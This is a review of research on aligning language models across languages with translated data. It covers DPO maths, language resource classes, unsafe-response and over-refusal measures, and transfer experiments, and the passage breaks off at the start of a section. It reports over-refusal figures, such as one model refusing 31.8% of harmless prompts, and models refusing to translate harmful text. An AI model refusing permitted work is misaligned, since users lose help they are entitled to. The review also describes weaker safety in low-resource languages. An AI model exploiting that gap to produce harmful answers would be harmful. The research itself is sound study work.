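# Aligning multilingual language models with translated data, and why gaps between languages persist

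## How models are aligned, and how translated data carries alignment to other languages

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called alignment, which teaches it to follow instructions, answer usefully and refuse harmful requests. Most of the data for this training is in English, but people use the models in hundreds of languages. The obvious way to extend alignment to those languages is to machine-translate the data. Researchers in multilingual alignment study how well this works and why models still behave worse in some languages than in others.

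### From pretraining to preference pairs

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model step by step to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This objective does not distinguish helpful continuations from harmful ones.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that most later work adapts. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Any two answers from a ranking form a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The team used these pairs to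 train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The prompts were mostly in English.

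To get from rankings to scores, reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores counts. A reward model could therefore score every Danish answer five points lower than its English counterpart and still rank two Danish answers correctly, a property that matters a good deal further on.

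Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The reinforcement learning step maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. That problem has an exact solution: the best possible model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives the reward as β times the log of how much likelier the answer has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the model π, the reference π_ref and the pair, with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻:

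lead = log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

loss = −log σ(β × lead)

The method is direct preference optimization (DPO). An answer's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), and the reward gap between the two answers in a pair is β × lead.

Suppose β is 0.1, and that partway through training the better answer of an English pair leads by 20 log-probability units. The reward gap is then 2.0 and the loss about 0.13. In the machine translation of the same pair, the better answer leads by only 1 unit, so the reward gap is 0.1 and the loss about 0.64. An untrained pair, which has no lead, has a loss of 0.69, so the model has learned little from the translated pair, while it has nearly finished learning the English one. The gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment) carries a weight of σ(−β × lead). This weight is 0.12 for the English pair and 0.48 for the translation,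 about four times as large.

That is the right thing to do if the translation is sound. If the translator garbled the better answer, the optimiser pushes just as hard towards the garbled text. And if the errors leave the "better" answer actually worse, so that the model puts it 10 units behind, the loss rises to 1.31 and the weight to 0.73. A high loss can mean that the model has not learned the lesson yet, or that the lesson is wrong, and nothing in the formula tells the two apart. (Loss values also compare only within one set-up, since some variants of DPO divide by the length of the answer and use a very different β.)

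*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) shows where languages enter this pipeline in a current pair of fully open Swiss models, whose predecessors were pretrained on text in over 1,000 languages. About 26% of the 3.7 million text examples in the SFT mixture are multilingual chat, and another 15% fall under a regional heading that includes Romansh and Swiss German. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, 50,000 of the 349,300 prompts are translated reasoning puzzles covering 12 languages. DPO then uses roughly 246,000 prompts, including some multilingual chat. The smaller model gets one more stage, which trains it to follow a published charter of principles. This stage is the most concerned with values but draws on the narrowest range of languages, since the team used 8,354 safety prompts from a dataset whose name labels it English.

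### Two senses of cross-lingual alignment

An older branch of language technology uses "cross-lingual alignment" in a different sense, which concerns representations. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) surveys this older sense. A model represents each sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. Two languages are weakly aligned if a sentence's vector is closer to its translation's vector than to that of any other sentence in the second language. Strong alignment also requires the translation to be closer than any other sentence in the sentence's own language. For example, "The dog is asleep" would have to be closer to its Bengali translation than to "The dog is awake".

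In the other sense, a model is aligned across languages if it is as helpful and as safe in Bengali as in English. Training on harmful requests in English is more likely to carry over to a Bengali request if the model represents the two similarly, but similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) notes that measures of vector similarity often correlate only loosely with task performance, especially when the model has to generate text. Transfer also does not require the full vectors to match. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that a classifier trained in one language can work in another by relying on a few shared directions. A model that generates text has to represent languages somewhat differently, to keep track of which one to answer in.

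### Four routes from English to another language

The approach that takes the least effort is to train a model in English and rely on its alignment transferring to other languages. Ouyang and colleagues saw an early sign of this transfer when their model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Safety has transferred less well, and the review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, cites early evidence that GPT-4 was less safe in languages with little digital text. It is still unclear whether training in one language can be enough or whether each language needs its own training on the same prompts. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on 12 European languages.

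The second route is to translate English prompts and answers and train the model on the result. The originals and their translations together are called parallel data. Developers use translation to get more data. *BYOL* (2026), a project on adding languages to existing models, starts from the Aya Dataset, which holds 204,000 human-written prompts and answers in 65 languages. Only 688 of them are in Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours. Machine translation from English, Italian, German, French and Spanish supplies most of the 10,884 Aya-based Chichewa samples in the training mixture.

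Clumsy translation does more harm in answers than in prompts, because SFT teaches a model to reproduce the answer and only respond to the prompt. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem for Romansh by machine-translating real Romansh text into German and training the model to turn the German back into the original Romansh, so it never learned to produce machine output. Another way is to translate only the prompts and let the model being trained write its own answers in the target language. Such answers are called on-policy data.

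Translating safety data raises further difficulties. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, observe that language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts because they have had safety training themselves. They also object that a translated prompt usually keeps the people, groups and events of the English original.

A third route takes only the reward signal from English. The model answers prompts in another language, such as Danish, and a reward model trained only on English preference data scores the answers. Developers then use the scores to build Danish preference pairs, without collecting preferences from Danish speakers. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) use the Bradley-Terry formula to argue that this should work. DPO depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the scores need not be comparable between Danish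 and English, as long as the ranking within Danish is right. The reward model also needs a base that knows the language, and if the base barely knows it, the ranking may be wrong.

The last route builds the comparison between languages into the training objective, whereas the loss in ordinary DPO doesn't refer to the English original of a translated pair. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the English reward gap on a frozen copy of the model and penalises the squared difference between the English gap and the gap in the other language. In the example above, an objective of this kind would pull the translated pair's 0.1 towards the English pair's 2.0. (*MPO* averages log-probabilities over the length of each answer, so the actual figures would differ.) Because the English gap is the target, the other language gets a poor target wherever the model is bad at separating better English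 answers from worse ones.

Lemofouet and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into methods that change the data, methods that change the training objective, and methods that edit the model's weights or layers directly.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Nearly every study in this field sorts languages by how much digital material they have. The usual reference is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It compares some 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for raw text, and finds six clusters, or classes. The table gives its figures, except the number of languages in class 3, which comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

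| Class | Languages | Speakers | Examples | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri | almost none of either kind |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | some raw text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Lao, Irish | a small set of labelled datasets |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew, Bengali | strong web presence, too little labelled data |
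| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean, Dutch | much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese | plenty of both |

The classes are rough. The 2022 table lists Slovene, the national language of an EU member state, as an example of class 0, which suggests that counting catalogue entries can badly misplace a language. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, but argues for redrawing the classes by how much text each language has in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that is closer to what models train on.

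Authors also disagree on which languages count as low-resource. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to both Bengali and Swahili, although Joshi and colleagues put Bengali in class 3 and Swahili in class 2. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Bengali, which has a large web presence, or Chichewa, which has far less, so naming the languages is more informative than using the label.

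### What the studies measure

The main measure in safety work is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely. Most papers call it the attack success rate, but they define it differently. Neuwinger and colleagues count a reply only if another language model judges that it complies unsafely. Zhao and colleagues count anything other than a meaningful refusal as unsafe, so an off-topic reply raises the rate. This difference hardly matters in English, but models follow instructions less reliably in languages with few resources, so part of a language gap under Zhao and colleagues' definition may come from confused replies rather than harmful ones.

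A model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The two measures can rank models differently. On translations of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues found an unsafe-response rate of 0.4% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and 4.2% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. But GPT-OSS also refused 31.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 3.2% for Gemma. These over-refusal rates are probably overestimates, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked prompts as harmless.

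The common measure of helpfulness is the win rate. A judge, usually another language model, compares two models' answers to the same prompt and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An average of 50% means parity. Many studies report a length-controlled version, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The result can depend on the choice of judge. When Zhang and colleagues compared one small model with the model it was trained from, its Danish win rate was 61.0% with one judge and 49.3% with another. This kind of win rate also does not measure the gap between languages, because a model might win 60% of comparisons in both English and Danish and still be much worse in Danish.

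A multilingual model must first reply in the user's language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that this is more fundamental than task performance, because evaluators have nothing to assess without a reply in the right language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual measure, the line-level pass rate, in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. It is the share of replies in which every line is in the language the user wanted. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 46.0% across 15 languages and zero in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, scored 99.0% on the same prompts.

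So the crude form of the failure has been fixable for some time, at least in languages of that size, but stray English is harder to remove. *TLPO* (2026) counts any English in the reply as an error. Four models passed that test 63.3% of the time on average, and 72.7% after DPO, though accuracy fell somewhat. The standard is arguably too strict, since people who write Japanese also use English terms such as "AI". But it catches failures that safety scores miss, because an English refusal to a user who reads only Hindi counts as safe.

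### Why a gap needs two numbers

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful prompts unsafely in English and 40% in another language, and new training lowers those rates to 2% and 12%. The gap between the languages has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10, but the ratio has grown from 4 to 6, so a paper could correctly report either a smaller or a larger disparity.

The gap in points and the ratio measure different things. The gap is the number of extra unsafe answers per hundred harmful prompts in the second language, and it has fallen by two thirds. The ratio of unsafe answers rises whenever English improves by the larger proportion, and it rose here because English lost 80% of its unsafe answers while the other language lost 70%. The ratio also depends on whether one counts unsafe or safe answers. Safe answers went from 90% to 98% in English and from 60% to 88% in the other language, so their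 ratio shrank from 1.5 to 1.1.

The same pattern appears in real results. After Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Google's Gemma-2, the unsafe-response rate on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, fell from 2.54% to 0.63% in English and from 20.32% to 16.51% in Bengali. The gap narrowed slightly, from 17.8 points to 15.9, but the ratio rose from 8 to 26. MultiJail has 315 prompts in each language, so the number of unsafe English answers fell from eight to two, and one more would have lowered the ratio to 17. The ratio is undefined when there are no unsafe answers in English, as for the open model Olmo-3.1-32B in the HarmBench results of Neuwinger and colleagues, where the rate was 0% on the English originals and 13.7% on their translations.

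## Training experiments with English-only and machine-translated data

Training a model only in English and relying on transfer to other languages requires no translation, so it is the baseline for judging translated data. The evidence on how well it works conflicts. Training on English preference pairs removed most of the toxic text that one model produced in 17 languages, but in another experiment, English safety training barely changed how a model answered harmful requests in French.

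### Toxic text and the neurons behind it

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) measured how often models continue a text with toxic language. Their test gives a model the start of a passage, often one that already contains abuse, and has it write the next 20 tokens. The model does this 25 times per prompt, and an automatic scorer called Perspective API rates each continuation. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 46.8% of prompts, on average across 17 languages. After DPO training on 24,576 English pairs, each consisting of a prompt with a toxic and a harmless continuation, the figure fell to 3.9%.

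Larger models improved less. Toxicity fell from 49.2% to 14.5% in the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B, and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23 8B. The training method, rather than size, may explain the difference. The team adjusted every weight in the small models but, to save memory, trained only add-on modules in the large ones, amounting to under 2% of the parameters. A small BLOOM model trained with add-on modules also stayed more toxic than the same model with every weight trained.

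Li and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. They treated part of each layer as a memory made of neurons, each with two vectors. The key vector detects a pattern in the text so far, and the closer the match, the more strongly the neuron activates. The value vector makes certain next tokens more likely, in proportion to that activation. The team trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction in the model's vectors that marks toxicity. They took the 100 value vectors closest to that direction and kept the 36 whose neurons activated while the model continued toxic English prompts.

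These neurons were multilingual. A single value vector promoted words on one theme, such as corruption, in English, Russian and other languages. When the team manually lowered the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good evidence that the neurons affect toxicity across languages, because the team had found them using only English text, but they ran the intervention only on mGPT. After the English DPO training, the same neurons activated less in every language.

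If the effect works through shared neurons, a language should benefit more when the model represents its sentences similarly to English ones. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. For 200 prompts, they checked how often the closest English sentence was the translation. In mGPT, retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage drop in toxicity at r = 0.73, so it accounts for about half the variation in that drop between languages. In three other models, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

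The correlation is hard to interpret. Romance and Germanic languages score high on both measures, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which have the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, show the smallest drops. Similarity of representations, relatedness to English and amount of pretraining text therefore all predict much the same ranking, and 17 languages are too few to separate their effects.

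### Refusals in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests whether training a model to refuse harmful requests transfers between languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built the RefusEU dataset, which has over 4,000 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. The preferred answer in each pair is a refusal. Language models wrote the harmful prompts directly in each language, following translated examples, so the prompts are not translations of one another. The researchers took 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop refusing, and applied DPO with different mixtures of languages.

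The table gives the average unsafe-response rates. The smaller languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
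| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training on English alone is not enough. Their results for the 70B model support this. After English-only training, it still answered 19.8% of harmful prompts unsafely in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. Their results for the 8B model do not support it, because English-only training left that model slightly safer than the full mixture did. The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training worked better than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the model answered 6.2% of harmful prompts unsafely after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training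 transferred poorly to English, where the model answered 35% of the prompts unsafely.

English-only training cut the share of the 8B model's replies that were in the user's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Since English refusals count as safe, some of the apparent transfer may just come from the model refusing in English. The 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language, and English-only training did worst with that model. But the English-only set is a twelfth the size of the full one, so the 70B comparison doesn't show whether the problem was too few languages or too little data.

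Every mixture probably looks more effective than it is, because Meta had already given these models safety training. A model that has lost its refusals may still recognise harmful requests in many languages, so a few thousand English pairs might restore an old behaviour instead of teaching a new one. The training data also contain no harmless prompts, and the team measured safety, knowledge and fluency but not over-refusal.

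Supervised fine-tuning has given less encouraging results. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on English safety data and tested them in Italian. The improvement sometimes did not carry over, and some models got worse. Fine-tuning on both languages did not solve the problem and repeatedly did worse than the other methods they tried. Rewording the model's instructions generally worked better. Italian has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain these failures.

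How well safety training transfers to other languages depends on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Gemma-2-9B had an unsafe-response rate of 1.2% on a translated set of harmful prompts after training on high-resource languages alone. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, had a rate of 5.9% on that set and 23.4% on MultiJail. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained on localised prompts in several languages, languages absent from the training data gained nearly as much as those in it.

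### Whether toxicity and refusal are different tasks

Li and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on the task, contrasting their result with earlier studies in which English training against malicious requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese. A model can avoid toxic text just by steering away from certain words and themes, since any bland continuation will do. Refusing a harmful request requires more, because the model has to work out what the user wants and then write a refusal that the user can read.

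But these experiments also used different training methods. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on 300 harmless sentences in a single language to reduce toxic continuations. Training on English sentences slightly raised the average toxicity of Aya Expanse 8B across the seven test languages. Spanish and German sentences lowered it by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while Hindi and Chinese ones raised it by 8 to 10. With so little data, the pattern may be partly noise.

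In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Li and colleagues also used, on English answers to harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers fell from 86% to 43% in English, but only from 75% to 71% on average across Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The rate rose in French. The table lists the English-only results. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

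| Source | Task | Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | avoid toxic text | DPO | Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Beniwal and colleagues | avoid toxic text | SFT | Aya Expanse 8B | 23.1 points | 25.0 points |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | refuse harmful requests | DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | refuse harmful requests | SFT | Llama 2 7B | 75.3% | 71.3% |

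English-only DPO worked on both tasks and English-only SFT worked on neither, so the training method explains these four results better than the task does. This may be because SFT only makes certain English sentences more likely, while DPO also makes bad answers less likely. That could suppress whatever produced the bad answers, which several languages may share. The four experiments also differ in data and models, so the comparison is loose.

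The effect of the training language seems to depend partly on the task. Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran their models on two toxicity benchmarks, where the altered models had started at about 20%. Every training mixture brought that below 5%, with only minor differences between mixtures. English alone did about as well as 12 languages at reducing toxic text, although on harmful requests the same 70B model was ten times as unsafe after English-only training. Even for toxicity, nobody has shown that training in English is enough for every language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English routinely do worse in low-resource languages and in those with complex word forms.

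### Translated safety data in high- and low-resource languages

Shen and colleagues ran the main early test of translated safety data. They first tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on harmful prompts in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They used NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, to translate the prompts, and to translate the answers back into English for grading. In the high-resource languages, which included Chinese, Russian and Turkish, between 0% and 2% of answers were harmful. In the low-resource languages, the rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. The low-resource average is 30%, although the paper's introduction gives 35%.

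The team sorted answers into harmful, harmless (refusals) and irrelevant. The harmful rate is the share of harmful answers among the first two groups, and the following rate is the share of all answers that were relevant. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, GPT-4 had a following rate of 65% and a harmful rate of 28%, so it gave harmful answers to about 18 of every 100 prompts. Under Zhao and colleagues' stricter definition, which also counts irrelevant answers as unsafe, the same answers would give a rate of 53%.

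For the training experiment, Shen and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic. They machine-translated its safety examples, again with NLLB-1.3B, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a balanced mixture of ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They also trained a reward model on the translated pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own aligned version, whose safety data Meta has not described in detail.

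| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no alignment | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| SFT, ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| SFT, English only | 65.6% | 79.6% | 14.0 |
| SFT, Kamba only | 74.8% | 81.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Translated fine-tuning cut the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. The paper reports the first figure as 23.0, and it also overstates two other high-resource drops by 3 points each. It gives the low-resource average for English-only SFT as 81.6%, but the five underlying rates average 79.6%. Methods that worked better in the high-resource languages tended to leave a wider gap between the two groups, and the gap was widest for Llama 2 Chat, the safest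 model in both.

Even the 9.8 points overstate the improvement in the low-resource languages. The untuned model gave relevant answers to only about a quarter of the prompts in those languages. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives about 20 harmful answers per 100 prompts, both before and after fine-tuning. The harmful rate fell because refusals replaced some of the irrelevant answers. In the high-resource languages, harmful answers did fall, from about 25 to 22 per 100 prompts.

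Reinforcement learning did worse because its reward model was poor. Given a good and a bad answer, the translated reward model picked the good one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance. The language model was therefore trained on nearly random rewards in Hausa and Igbo, and on only weakly informative ones in French. This is stronger evidence against that reward model than against multilingual reinforcement learning.

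### Whether pretraining is the bottleneck

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between languages to pretraining. They argue that the alignment stage cannot have favoured French over Igbo, because its training data were balanced across languages. Training on English halved the rate of harmful responses in English, but after training on Kamba alone, the rate in Kamba went from 74% to 75%. They infer that the model had seen too little text in languages such as Kamba and Igbo during pretraining to learn from safety examples in them.

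The untuned model had almost no gap in its harmful rate because nobody had yet trained it to refuse in any language. Its instruction-following rate, which doesn't depend on safety training, was already 33.0% in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones before alignment, which is consistent with the model understanding low-resource languages less well.

The claim about balanced data is weaker, because the languages had equal amounts of data but probably not equal quality. A translation model trained on little Kamba text translates into it poorly. Poor translation would produce all of these results: useless training examples, a reward model with near-chance accuracy, and garbled test prompts that get irrelevant answers. Shen and colleagues list translation noise as a limitation, but their design cannot separate its effects from those of a lack of pretraining.

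To test directly whether a shortage of pretraining text causes the gap, the researchers gave the same translated fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 55.0% in the high-resource languages and 68.2% in the low-resource ones. Both figures are 2.4 points lower than without the extra pretraining, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of text were the cause, the low-resource languages should have improved more. The test is weak evidence either way, though, because the paper does not report how much Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu text ALMA was trained on.

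In RefusEU, by contrast, training on Latvian alone cut the unsafe-response rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, so safety examples in a smaller language can work. This fits the pretraining explanation, because the model was newer and presumably knew Latvian far better than Llama 2 knew Kamba. But the prompts and answers were also written in Latvian rather than machine-translated, so the result fits the translation explanation equally well. Testing the same model with both human and machine translations of the same safety training data, in a language like Igbo, would separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did so.

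### Preference pairs that count against translated text

Better translation does not rescue SFT entirely. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated 20,000 instruction examples into six European languages with a 27-billion-parameter translation model. Fine-tuning on them lowered scores on a broad set of language tests in nearly every case, by up to 11.3 points in Italian. Translation was only part of the trouble, since fine-tuning their 3-billion-parameter model on the original English examples cost it 2.8 points in English. But in five of the six other languages, the translated examples cost that model more. (Each language has its own tests, so the comparison is rough.)

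In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages, then generated new pairs of answers instead of translating existing preference pairs. One answer in each pair came from Command R+, a multilingual model that replied directly in the target language. The other came from Command, a mainly English model, whose English answer they then translated. A reward model ranked the translated answer second 91% of the time, so most pairs trained the new model to avoid sounding translated.

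The team used these pairs to train Aya-23 8B with either DPO or an online form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Aya-23 on 200 prompts in each of 23 languages. The figures in the table are converted from the team's results to count a tie as half a win.

| Preference data | Prompts | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, online reinforcement learning |
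|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 51.4% | 53.8% |
| Five languages | 50,000 | 52.4% | 59.3% |
| 23 languages | 50,000 | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| 23 languages | 230,000 | 55.6% | 58.2% |

Because the first three mixtures are the same size, this comparison separates the effect of more languages from the effect of more data, which are mixed together in the RefusEU results. English-only data helped a little. Under online reinforcement learning, replacing four fifths of the English with Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese helped much more. It even helped in languages missing from the training data, where the win rate was 53.5% after English-only training and 59.7% after training on five languages. Training on all 23 languages brought a further gain on summarisation but not on open-ended prompts. DPO, by contrast, gained little from five languages and more from 23, perhaps because each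 language needed its own examples.

Under online reinforcement learning, the model trained on 23 languages improved more than the English-only model even in English, despite seeing only about 2,000 English prompts. However, the English test had only 200 prompts, so the win rates could easily be off by several points.

The reward model is probably a large part of why reinforcement learning worked here after failing in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Dang and colleagues' reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages. But Aya-23 already supported all of those languages, and none was as low-resource as Kamba or Igbo. The experiment also measured helpfulness, not safety.

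In the English pairs neither answer was a translation, so the model could learn to avoid translated-sounding text only from the multilingual mixtures. Part of the mixtures' advantage over English-only data may come from that lesson and not from the variety of languages. Dang and colleagues did not test ordinary pairs in five languages, which would have separated the two effects.

### Selective translation for Hindi

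Some parts of a training example should not be translated at all. A program stops working if a translator renders its commands in Hindi. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, translate English training data into Hindi while leaving certain material alone. The exceptions were:

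- code, web addresses, file paths and email addresses
- tables, lists and markup tags
- mathematical symbols and technical abbreviations
- examples that would lose their point in Hindi

The model also translated each prompt or answer as a whole, where ordinary systems often go line by line.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, so a team at the chip company NVIDIA used a classifier to pick out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, and translated them with Google's ordinary translation service. The other 95% allow a comparison between the two translators. The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, already adapted to Hindi, on 200,000 English examples plus between 20,000 and 200,000 Hindi examples from either source.

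The paper reports that selective translation consistently did better than Google's translations, and it did in all 20 comparisons that used up to 100,000 quality-filtered Hindi examples. With the full, unfiltered 200,000, however, Google's translations did better on three of the four tests. After a further round of DPO, selective translation's advantage had mostly disappeared. On Hindi instruction-following, for instance, the model trained on Google's translations scored slightly higher with or without filtering. Filtering removed about half the data and changed the scores little, so the noise it removed seems to have done little harm.

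The team also asked whether the mixture needs the English originals, and concluded that they are crucial. Judging by the team's own results, though, their importance seems to depend on how much Hindi data there is. The table shows accuracy with and without the 200,000 English examples.

| Hindi examples | Maths in Hindi, without / with English | Instructions in Hindi, without / with English | Instructions in English, without / with English |
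|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 29.5% / 38.7% | 36.6% / 45.4% | 34.5% / 50.8% |
| 60,000 | 36.1% / 42.2% | 44.1% / 45.4% | 44.0% / 51.0% |
| 100,000 | 39.0% / 40.9% | 45.1% / 46.4% | 45.7% / 50.8% |

Adding English data raised scores on both Hindi tests by about 9 points when there were 20,000 Hindi examples, but by less than 2 points when there were 100,000. English data thus seem to act mainly as a substitute for missing Hindi data, at least on tests in Hindi. They remain useful for preserving the model's English, where they still added 5 points. On Hindi maths, training on 20,000 Hindi examples alone worked about as well as training on 200,000 English examples alone, which reached 30.1%.

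Paul and colleagues included unsafe examples in the training but reported no safety test, so the study doesn't show whether translation preserved the refusals. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, developers must also choose the language of that reasoning. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, 2026), a five-week student project, found that safety fine-tuning with translated reasoning did better than English-only training, often even on English tests.

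### Small models and machine graders

Open models make these experiments possible because researchers can hold the model fixed and change only the training data, which nobody outside the companies can do with the leading commercial systems. But apart from one 70-billion-parameter model, every model these teams trained had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Model size can change the results, as it did for English-only data in RefusEU, so experiments on small models are a poor guide to whether a much larger one needs translated safety data.

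Machine graders also limit which languages researchers can study. Li and colleagues chose their 17 languages because Perspective API could score them, which ruled out the low-resource languages where English training is most likely to fail. Shen and colleagues did study such languages, but they relied on GPT-4 to grade answers that a small model had translated into English. A harmful answer in Igbo might be translated into nonsense and counted as irrelevant, and the team did not have the resources for a careful human check.

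In RefusEU, two classifiers decided whether an answer was safe, with GPT-4o-mini settling disagreements. The same two classifiers had earlier selected the training pairs, so the training pushed the models towards answers that these graders accept. A manual audit of 1,200 training examples found that every preferred answer was a valid refusal, but it did not test the grading of the models' own replies. When compared on the prompts, the graders agreed on a little over 90% of labels. Errors of that size could explain the one-point difference between English-only training and the full mixture at 8 billion parameters, but they are far too small to explain a fall from 59.4% to 2.5%.

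## Training experiments with reward signals taken from English

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on translated pairs, but it was no better than chance in low-resource languages. The alternative is to have a judge trained on English preferences score the language model's own answers in the target language.

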